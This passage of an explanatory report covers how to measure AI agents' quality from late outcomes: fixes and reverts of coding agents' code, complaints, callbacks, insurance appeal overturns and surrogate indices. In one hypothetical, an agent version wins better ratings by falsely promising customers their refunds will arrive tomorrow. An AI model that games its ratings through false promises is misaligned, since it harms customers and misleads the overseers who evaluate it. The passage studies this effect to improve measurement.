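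Among the verified fixes to agents' work, the agent that made the original change opened 69.6%, and people opened 27.4%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that review time and the amount of discussion before a merge hardly distinguished the merges that later needed a fix from those that didn't. Within a project, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

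The agents rank differently on reverts. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 11.5% of merged human pull requests had a revert within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ detectably from the human rate.

These figures need caution because Kraishan counted commits with revert-style messages on the file that each pull request had changed most, and such a commit may undo somebody else's work. That may explain why the human rate is so much higher than the 2.34% with a verified fix, although its window is also three times as long. The Codex figure is also hard to compare with the human rate. It covers 17,756 merges, but the projects in the human sample contained only 9,750 agent pull requests of any kind, so at least 8,000 of the Codex merges must come from other projects,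 where reverts may be less common.

Public projects may not resemble companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, while the share that were reverts fell slightly.

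That share can fall just because output is growing, since reverts undo older changes while the total includes the newest ones. For example, a team might revert 5% of its changes a month after merging them. If it merges 100 changes one month and 200 the next, the five reverts in the second month equal only 2.5% of that month's changes. At this company, though, total volume grew by about 9% a month on average, so a one-month lag would lower the share by less than a tenth of its value.

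The decline in human review is a bigger concern, because if fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults to revert. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. However, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written merge with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage.

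### Following single lines

Other studies follow every line that a pull request adds and compare how soon agents' and people's lines change. They usually report a *hazard ratio*, which is the rate at which agents' unchanged lines get their first change, divided by the same rate for people's lines. For example, if bug fixes change 2 of every 10,000 unchanged human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that they change 3 of every 10,000 unchanged agent lines of the same age.

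If the hazard ratio stays constant, the share of agent lines that survive to any age equals the human share raised to the power of that ratio. For example, if 90% of human lines survive and the ratio is 1.5, then 85.4% of agent lines survive (0.9^1.5). Researchers estimate the ratio with *Cox regression*. Each time a line changes, the method compares it with all lines still unchanged at that age. Like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, it uses unfinished cases.

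Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and compared agent-written lines with human-written lines within each project. The hazard ratio of agent to human lines was 1.11 for changes of any kind (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which is consistent with no difference. It was 1.49 for corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), with an interval of 1.05 to 2.12. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

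The agents' lines were younger on average than the human lines, so the raw totals make the agents look better than a fair comparison would. In those totals, 75.8% of the agents' lines survived to the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of human lines. Comparing callback rates for cases of different ages has the same problem.

*Will It Survive?*, by Rahman and colleagues, also compared code within projects but found that agents' lines changed later than people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. The difference was statistically significant when every pull request counted equally, but not when every line did.

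### Why the verdicts conflict

The studies use different data, but they also measure differently. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the method. They used 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects, and varied nine choices:

- how to follow a line when code moves
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
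- what counts as a modification
- how to infer the reason for it
- whether to compare code across projects or only within them
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to watch
- how to identify who made the change

They then built a *specification curve*, which repeats an analysis under every workable combination of choices, each called a *specification*, and shows all the results together. Of the 88 specifications, 44 were for Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer, and 44 were for the other four agents, which developers supervise more closely.

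Devin's result depended mostly on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. Of the 22 specifications that compare Devin with people across projects, 15 showed that Devin's code changed sooner when the calculation treated every line as independent. But lines are not independent, because a formatting tool may change thousands of them in one commit, which is evidence of a single decision. *Clustering* the errors by project accounts for this by treating projects, rather than lines, as the independent units. With clustering, only 3 of the 22 specifications still showed that Devin's code changed sooner. In one analysis, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio widened from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

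Even those three verdicts may be due to chance. The researchers shuffled the agent and human labels 500 times and repeated the analysis, and 35% of the shuffles produced three or more. Comparisons within projects showed no difference in any of the 22 specifications, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and people's. With so few, the researchers could reliably detect only a gap of more than threefold, in either direction, so Devin's code could still be substantially better or worse than people's.

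Devin's results also depend on the unit counted, because a single pull request contains 42% of all the lines it added, and developers later changed only 5% of those lines. Devin's hazard ratio across projects is 0.90 if every line counts equally, 1.19 if every pull request does, and 1.56 if every block of lines does. *Will It Survive?* illustrates the problem with an invented project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that a developer soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody changes. Developers have then modified 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. Both figures are correct, but the second better describes how an agent's typical contribution fares.

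The finding about corrective changes depends on how researchers classify the reason for a change. When Rahman and colleagues applied a design like Xia and Miller's to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with language models, and neither differed significantly from 1. The language models' labels are more credible because they matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other, while the keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched a person's on 100 commits. Their result is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues' data do not confirm it.

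The result was more consistent for the four supervised agents, whose code changed later than people's in 42 of 44 estimates. The difference was significant in 24. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Agents' code may change no more often than people's overall but still need more corrections. That would fit both Xia and Miller's figure of 1.49 for corrective changes and the odds ratio of 1.62 from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who counted only verified fixes. These two studies are the best evidence that agents' work needed somewhat more repair, because they use different datasets and both compare code within projects.

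Studies of who maintains agents' code also count different things. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, counting modifications of every kind. The finding that agents mostly fix their own work covers only verified fixes, so the two results can both be true.

The paper ends with a ten-point checklist for future studies. The last column gives an example of why each point mattered in its data.

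| Choice | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Follow each line through moves and renames, and try a second method | Only 36% of the changes found by line number were real, against 99% with the better method |
| Files and weighting | Leave out third-party and generated files, keep all lines, and report results per line and per pull request | Third-party and generated files raised the share of human lines that changed from 25% to 47% |
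| Modification | Separate changes to the code's structure from changes to names or formatting | 19% of edits to a line's content altered only spacing |
| Reason | Prefer validated language models to keywords, and label by hand where models disagree | Unanimous labels from three models matched the human label 86% of the time, two-to-one majorities 54% |
| Comparison | Compare within projects, and state the smallest detectable difference | Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 across projects and 1.06 within them |
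| Uncertainty | Cluster errors by project, and test against shuffled labels | Clustering by pull request alone left 9 of Devin's 15 "sooner" verdicts |
| Window | State the follow-up time and which changes it excludes, and try a longer one | Requiring eight months removed 62% of Devin's lines and moved the ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| Maintainer | State the unit, the window and the rule for identifying who made a change | Agents made 26% of follow-up pull requests to Devin's code within 30 days, but 14% over the full period |
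| Time | Check whether the hazard ratio changes with age, and if so report it by period | For the supervised agents, it was 1.20 in the first 30 days and 0.45 in the next 60 |
| Reporting | Publish the whole specification curve | Single specifications could make Devin's code look longer-lived, shorter-lived or no different |

### What does a fix mean?

Developers fix a fault only if someone runs the code, notices the problem and thinks it is worth fixing. If the shop's agent writes an export feature that nobody opens, the feature will get no fixes however badly it works. The refund code, which runs a thousand times a week, will get fixes even if it is much better written. A low fix rate can therefore mean that the code is good or that nobody uses it. A company that logs how often each part of its software runs could compare fixes among parts with similar use.

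Active projects also change and fix more code, whoever wrote it. Comparing agents with people in the same project removes much of this effect, but agents and people may work on different parts of the project. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in test files and newly created files were about 40% less likely to change at any moment, and that the supervised agents wrote more of both. Adjusting for the kind of file made little difference to their result. A single project can still be misleading. In one, developers changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of people's. In another, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of people's.

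The label "fix" can mislead as well. In the project lingo.dev, a commit whose title begins with "fix:" was the first to modify 128 of Devin's lines. It only changed their style to pass an automatic check, but a study that classified commits by title would count 128 corrected lines. An early change can also continue unfinished work. When Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of Devin's changes to its own code, 14 continued the original task or moved on to the next in a series. Agents also make bugs easier to fix, so a rise in fixes may mean that a team is clearing old bugs.

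A fix also reflects how a project checks an agent's work. In Xia and Miller's data, the hazard of agents' lines relative to human ones was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is a correlation, and projects that review less may differ in other ways, but it is a reason to treat a fix rate as a result of both the agent and its reviewers.

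None of these studies assigned tasks at random, so the agents may have had easier tasks, as they did at Alibaba. Rahman and colleagues also checked 200 pull requests from the supposedly human group, and estimate that 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship that the dataset had missed and 21% came from automation bots. Excluding the bots hardly changed the results.

### Which agents do the figures describe?

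The studies by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and by Kraishan, and both studies by Rahman and colleagues, used AIDev, so their results are not independent. The agents' pull requests in these studies date from late December 2024 to the end of July 2025, and Rahman's team followed the code until the end of 2025. There is little data on some agents. For example, only 63 of Claude Code's merges in *Who Finishes the Job?* had the full 30 days of follow-up, and two of them needed a verified fix.

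Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, and He and colleagues' data run to April 2026. The company's developers used Cursor and Claude Code during a period when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the usage logs do not record which model anyone used. AIDev identifies agents by clues such as branch names and bot accounts, which reveal the product but not the model. The fix rates therefore describe products over several months rather than any single agent version. To measure one version, a team would have to record the model, instructions and tools with every merge, then wait for fixes.

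## What do complaints, callbacks and overturned decisions show?

Complaints, callbacks and appeals, unlike code fixes, enter the record only if the affected person speaks up. In the simplest form,

complaints = cases × failure rate × reporting rate,

where the *reporting rate* is the chance that a person who suffered a failure reports it.

Suppose the shop's agent closes 1,000 refund cases and fails on 60 of them, and half of the affected customers complain, producing 30 complaints. A new version of the agent then fails on 80 cases out of 1,000, but the shop has made its contact form harder to find, so only 30% of the affected customers complain, producing 24 complaints. Complaints have fallen by a fifth even though failures have risen by a third, and the number of affected customers who don't complain has gone from 30 to 56. Judged by complaint counts, the new version will look better than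 the old one whenever fewer than 37.5% of its affected customers complain.

The formula leaves out people who complain when nothing went wrong. If 1% of the customers with successful refunds also complain, the totals become about 39 and 33, and comparing them still leads to the wrong conclusion.

### Who reports a failure?

Reporting rates can differ between groups of customers. Suppose half of the shop's 1,000 cases come from app users and half from phone customers. The agent fails 20 app users, of whom 75% complain, and 40 phone customers, of whom 25% complain. The shop gets 15 complaints from app users and 10 from phone customers, although the agent failed phone customers twice as often.

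Reporting rates are hard to measure because an organisation seldom knows who suffered a failure. Appeals against health insurers are easier to study, since an insurer has a list of everyone it turned down. The best data come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. These insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it.

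*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019. The share ranged from 1.6% at the insurer Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. In government-run traditional Medicare, people appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment in 2022 and 19.6% of those for non-emergency ambulance transport. Some of these denials were justified, so these figures aren't strictly the rates at which people report mistakes. But a thirteenfold difference between two services makes it risky to assume that people report mistakes at the same rate everywhere. Because appeals became more common, an insurer that made the same decisions in 2019 and 2024 and lost the same share of appeals would have had 53% more denials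 overturned in 2024.

The amount at stake probably influences whether people challenge a decision. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) covers three kinds of care that follow a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals (average cost $43,000 per stay), 31% for inpatient rehabilitation ($24,000) and 18% for skilled nursing facilities ($16,000). Three services are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern suggests that many small failures could produce fewer complaints than a few expensive ones.

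The effort of complaining probably matters as well. In an interview for *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), health-policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people in cognitive decline are badly placed to appeal, and that the relatives who step in may never have dealt with such care before. An AI agent can add to the effort. Neely (2026), in *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)*, cites a survey in which 44% of customers said that companies' use of AI had made it harder to reach a person. The figure comes from a campaign group, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, customers may report a smaller share of problems just when a company introduces an agent and starts comparing complaints before and after.

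### What counts as a callback?

Call centres often track *first-contact resolution*, the share of cases that customers do not have to raise again. They usually calculate it as 100% minus the callback rate, so the result depends on how long they watch for callbacks and on the *matching rule*, which determines whether a later contact belongs to an earlier case.

The table shows the refund example under three windows and three matching rules. In this example, 6% of cases eventually lead to a callback, after 10 days on average. The figures are based on the assumptions that 40% of callbacks arrive in the original conversation and that each customer contacts the shop about something else once every 300 days on average.

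| Contacts that count | Within 3 days | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| On the same issue | 1.6% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Any contact from the customer | 2.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The agent is equally good in every cell, yet its measured first-contact resolution ranges from 85.3% to 99.4%. Counting only contacts in the same conversation misses most callbacks, while counting any contact within thirty days picks up mostly unrelated ones. Counting every later fix to a busy file in software has a similar problem.

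If the shop can't label issues reliably, it can use similar customers with no recent case to estimate how many contacts are unrelated. Suppose 9.5% of those customers get in touch in any thirty-day period. The estimated callback rate is then 1 − (1 − 0.147)/(1 − 0.095), or 5.7%. The correction fails if people who have just asked for a refund are more likely to contact the shop about unrelated issues, which they may well be.

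No matching rule can find customers who give up before reaching anyone. Suppose 100 customers with failed refunds phone the shop, each attempt has an 80% chance of getting through, and half of those who don't get through try again. They make about 111 attempts, and 89 customers reach someone. If the chance of getting through drops to 30%, they make about 154 attempts and only 46 reach someone. The shop logs about half as many callbacks even though it receives more calls. A vendor that charges for each resolved case could bill for the 54 customers who gave up, so abandoned calls and chats are worth counting alongside callbacks.

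In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voicebot had, it said, reduced calls by 2,000 a week. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the Finance Sector Union disputed the reduction, using information from its members, and took a complaint to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. According to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank then conceded that calls had risen, and managers had been using overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank let the affected staff keep their jobs or take voluntary redundancy, and admitted an "error" to Information Age, which reported the reversal in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*.

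Calls may have risen because the voicebot left problems unsolved or for some unrelated reason, and comparing total volumes doesn't show which. But staff hours are a useful check on any claimed reduction, because they don't depend on which calls the bank decides to count.

### How many denials were wrong?

Unlike most complaints, an appeal produces a ruling on whether the original decision was right, but the ruling covers only the appealed case. Suppose an insurer's AI agent denies 1,000 claims, 100 claimants appeal, and reviewers overturn 80 of the denials. Even if every ruling is correct, the agent's error rate on these denials could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

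In general, with *D* denials, *A* appeals and *V* overturned denials, the error rate among all denials lies between

V/D and (V + D − A)/D.

The gap between these bounds, 8% and 98%, is the share of denials that nobody appealed, here 90%. Collecting more cases doesn't narrow it if the proportions stay the same.

The overturn rate of 80% equals the error rate only if rightly and wrongly denied claimants are equally likely to appeal. Otherwise the two are related by

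odds of an overturn = odds of an error × (appeal rate of the wrongly denied / appeal rate of the rightly denied).

An overturn rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that an appealed denial was wrong. If wrongly denied claimants are ten times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones, the odds of an error across all denials are 0.4 to 1, and the error rate is 29%. If they are half as likely to appeal, perhaps because the agent makes most of its mistakes on people too ill to object, the error rate is 89%. The overturn rate can also rise as an agent improves. Suppose the error rate falls from 29% to 20%, but claimants get better at recognising hopeless appeals, so that wrongly denied claimants go from ten times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones to twenty times. The overturn rate then rises from 80% to 83%.

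In the best-known account of this kind of selection, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein examine which legal disputes reach trial. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 in total. If both think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, they can save the $30,000 by settling for about $90,000. They have reason to go to court only if the plaintiff's estimate of that chance is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. Such disagreements are rare in clear cases, so most trials are about close ones, and plaintiffs tend to win about half of them whether the law favors plaintiffs or defendants.

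The 50% prediction holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake and judge their chances fairly accurately. If a defendant fears the precedent a loss would set, it will settle its weaker cases and win more than half of the rest. Insurance appeals don't fit the model neatly, since patients don't usually negotiate with the insurer before appealing. But in both settings, the success rate among disputed decisions depends on who chose to dispute them and who chose to give in, and it can stay the same while the quality of the underlying decisions changes a great deal.

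### The Medicare Advantage figures

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests. Of these denials, 11.5% were appealed, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. If the overturned denials were wrong and the upheld ones were right, between 9% and 98% of all denials were wrong, or about 380,000 to 4 million, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

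Figures for single services come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examines June 2024 requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. The last column below uses the formula, assuming every ruling was right.

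| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulances, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% to 86% |
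| Traditional Medicare, equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% to 99% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice that for long-term care hospitals, but the ranges overlap so much that the hospital denials could have been wrong more often. In traditional Medicare, people appealed few equipment denials and won most of those appeals, while they appealed many ambulance denials and lost most. This pattern would make sense if people who rarely appeal pick only their strongest cases. But Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate among the large insurers and also the lowest overturn rate, at 51.0%.

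From its 95% figure, HHS OIG concludes only that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern. Even this assumes that an overturned denial was a mistake. Connole reports that the insurers' trade association, AHIP, replied that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider has since sent information missing from the original request. If this explains 20 of the 80 reversals in the invented example, the bounds become 6% and 96%.

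Insurers may also reverse denials for strategic reasons. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the plan's official star rating. KFF suggests that an insurer may therefore prefer to reverse the denial itself. Such a reversal is more like one of Priest and Klein's settlements than a verdict. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) attributes an alternative explanation to the inspector general, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers examine appeals more closely. Either explanation would help explain why insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the Affordable Care Act marketplace, neither of which automatically sends upheld denials to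 outside review.

The drop from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 is weak evidence that the decisions improved. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, weighted by their enrolment. The insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate bounds from the new figures. A rule the government proposed in 2026 would require them to publish those counts.

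An agent that denies an incomplete request may have decided correctly on the information it had, or it may have been wrong not to ask for the missing paperwork. An organisation auditing its own agent can tell these apart only if it saves the file as it stood at the time of the decision and records a reason for every reversal. Yaver recommends requiring insurers to give such reasons.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

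naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of the patient Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth uses the tool in place of doctors to deny care, and knows that it has a "90% error rate". They also allege, "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed after an internal appeal or a hearing before an administrative law judge, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

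If both figures were right, 90% would be the overturn rate among appeals, and the error rate among all denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%, because the other 99.8% of denials were never appealed. The 0.2% appeal rate is also doubtful. The complaint's footnote cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, and the appeal rate for prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage is more than fifty times as high.

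In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation about reversals and suggests that the allegation rests on market-wide data. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians deny coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. The company says care coordinators use the tool to plan patients' discharge and help schedule reviews, and have not used it for prior authorisation since May 2023.

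That date affects how to read the newer statistics. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing-facility admission in June 2024, compared with 11% at insurers that processed requests themselves, and that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. For UnitedHealth's own plans the figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These were all prior authorisation decisions, so if the company's account is correct, nH Predict had no part in them and the figures can't measure its accuracy. They are still a reason to worry about naviHealth's reviews as a whole.

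The court has yet to decide whose account is right. It dismissed most of the claims in February 2025, leaving the question of whether UnitedHealth failed to follow its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) defers the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but entitles the plaintiffs to documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is good evidence that decisions changed, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

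### Finding the silent failures

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that nobody complained about. In the example with 1,000 denials, suppose reviewers re-examine 100 of the 900 unappealed ones and find 15 wrong. That suggests about 135 wrong denials among the unappealed cases, which, added to the 80 overturned on appeal, gives an estimated total of 215. The plausible range for the error rate is then about 15% to 28%, compared with 8% to 98% before the review. The reviewers should not know which cases went to appeal, and giving them some appealed cases as well would show whether they apply the same standard as the appeals officers.

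For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records for some. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials that year.

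Both figures could be right under a single definition of error only if wrongly denied patients were at least 27 times as likely to appeal as rightly denied ones. It seems more likely that insurers reversed many denials because they received new paperwork or wanted to avoid outside review. Either way, using the overturn rate as the error rate would overstate the error rate about sixfold.

A random audit can also be used to estimate the reporting rate. In the week when the shop received 24 complaints, 976 customers were silent. If an employee checks 200 of their cases and finds 11 failed refunds, the estimated total is 24 + 976 × 11/200, or 78 failures, of which customers reported 31%. The total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 105. The shop would need to check about 940 silent cases from each agent version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in silent failures from 30 to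 56 per 1,000 cases. Checking refunds against the payment ledger is cheap, but checking advice requires a person and costs much more.

An easier method uses complaints about something the agent doesn't affect. Suppose the shop's warehouse delivers the same number of parcels late in both periods, but complaints about late parcels fall from 100 to 60. Customers have apparently become 40% less likely to complain. Refund complaints fell from 30 to 24, a ratio of 0.8. Dividing this by the parcel ratio of 0.6 gives 1.33, so the estimate is that failed refunds rose by about a third, which matches the actual increase.

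The calculation gives only the relative change in failures, so the shop wouldn't know whether they rose from 60 to 80 or from 300 to 400. The counts are also so small that the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.5, and it would take about ten weeks of similar data to narrow that to between 1.1 and 1.6. The method assumes that the reporting rate changed equally for both kinds of complaint. That might be true if the contact form became harder to find, but not if the agent told refund customers to wait thirty days, which would discourage only their complaints. The shop couldn't detect that drop in reporting from the parcel complaints.

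The shop can also make complaining easier, for instance by writing to customers two weeks after a refund to ask whether the money arrived, with a single button for "no". In *Defensive Marketing Strategy by Customer Complaint Management* (1987), Claes Fornell and Birger Wernerfelt argue from an economic model that a company should often encourage more of its dissatisfied customers to complain, because it can compensate those who do and keep their business, but it loses those who leave silently.

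An agent looks worse at first when complaining becomes easier. If a message asking customers to report problems raises the reporting rate from 30% to 60%, complaints about the same 80 failures rise from 24 to 48. A shop that sends the message to a random half of its customers can measure this effect and compare agent versions within each half. Customers who complain only when asked may have smaller problems, so the shop should also record how much each failure cost the customer.

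## Can an early signal stand in for a late outcome?

Callbacks take weeks to arrive, but customers rate the refund agent as soon as the chat ends. If satisfied customers rarely call back, the shop could judge a new version by its ratings instead of waiting for callbacks. Statisticians call an early signal, or a combination of several, a *surrogate* when they use it to estimate a late outcome.

Medical researchers have long used surrogates, such as tumour size in place of survival in cancer trials. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the standard condition for a valid surrogate, which is that the treatment must carry no further information about the outcome once the surrogate is known. Patients whose tumours have shrunk to the same size must have the same chance of survival, whichever drug they took. In the refund example, the treatment is the agent version. Satisfied customers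 must be equally likely to call back whichever version they used, and the same must hold for dissatisfied customers. A correlation between ratings and callbacks under the old version can't establish this, because it contains no information about the new one.

### The surrogate index

A single signal rarely meets Prentice's condition, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method uses an experimental dataset that records the treatment and the early signals, but not yet the late outcome. It also uses a historical dataset that records early signals and late outcomes, but not necessarily the treatment.

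The first step is to fit a model to the historical data that predicts the late outcome *Y* from the early signals *S* and from characteristics *X* that were fixed before the treatment. This prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The second step is to calculate the index for every case in the experiment. The third is to compare the groups:

estimated effect = average μ in the treated group − average μ in the control group.

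Suppose satisfied customers have called back 4% of the time and dissatisfied ones 14%. Under the old version, 80% of customers are satisfied, so the average index is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14%, or 6%. If the new version raises satisfaction to 90%, the average falls to 5%, and the shop expects one fewer callback per 100 cases.

The estimate is right under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means nothing unmeasured influences both which version handles a case and how the case turns out. Random assignment ensures this. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition. *Comparability* means cases with the same early signals and characteristics have the same average outcome in the experiment as in the historical data. It would fail if, for example, the historical callbacks came from a period when banks processed refunds unusually slowly.

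Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets, because no case has both its treatment and its late outcome on record. They tested the method on an experiment whose late outcomes were known, a 1980s trial of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. They hid the later results and built an index from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using 13,725 people in three other places as the historical sample. Using the index, they estimated that the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.1 points, compared with 6.4 in the full experimental data. The effect over the first six quarters alone would have overstated the rise, at 11.7 points, because the benefit faded.

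The result is encouraging, but it depended on the assumptions and on having enough early data. With only one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points. Without surrogacy, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall to a 12.4-point rise.

### When better ratings bring more callbacks

Now suppose the new version wins its extra ratings by telling customers, without checking, that their money will arrive tomorrow. As a result, 8% of its satisfied customers call back instead of 4%. The actual callback rate is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 14%, or 8.6%. The shop expected the rate to fall by 1 percentage point, but it rises by 2.6. Even a much smaller increase would erase the predicted improvement, which disappears once more than 5.1% of satisfied customers call back.

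This is the *surrogate paradox*. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate usually goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, shows how this can happen. With a valid surrogate, the only path goes from the version to the rating and then to the callback. The false promise adds an arrow directly from the version to the callback, but the index captures only the path through the rating.

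The paradox can also occur without that extra arrow. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a diagram in which the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate, but an unrecorded variable has arrows to both the surrogate and the outcome. In its example, people with more free time watch more on a streaming service and are also less likely to cancel. The correlation between watching and staying therefore exaggerates how many more customers the service would keep by getting people to watch more.

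For the shop, the hidden variable could be temperament. Suppose half of its customers are easy-going and half are demanding.

| | Satisfied, old version | Satisfied, new version | Callbacks if satisfied | Callbacks if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going | 90% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Demanding | 70% | 66% | 8.5% | 18.5% |

Under the old version, as before, 80% of customers are satisfied, and the callback rate is 4% for satisfied customers and 14% for dissatisfied ones. The new version raises satisfaction to 83%, so the index predicts a callback rate of 5.7%. The true rate is 6.2%, because the new version pleased people who were never going to call back and annoyed some who were likely to. All of the new version's dissatisfied customers are demanding, so 18.5% of them call back instead of 14%. This violates Prentice's condition even though nobody made a false promise.

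Several early signals together can predict a late outcome better than one. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser that uses clicks to predict purchases. The prediction works for informative advertisements but not for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website should reduce the error. They expect using several tests to help in schools too, where relying on a single test encourages "teaching to the test".

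The shop's payment ledger is a better signal than customer ratings because the agent can't change it by persuading the customer. In the earlier example, 54% of failed refunds led to a recorded callback, compared with 0.7% of successful ones. If failed refunds caused the new version's extra callbacks, the ledger would show that about 15% of refunds had failed instead of 10%, and an index based on the ledger would give the correct callback rate of 8.6%.

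### What online platforms have found

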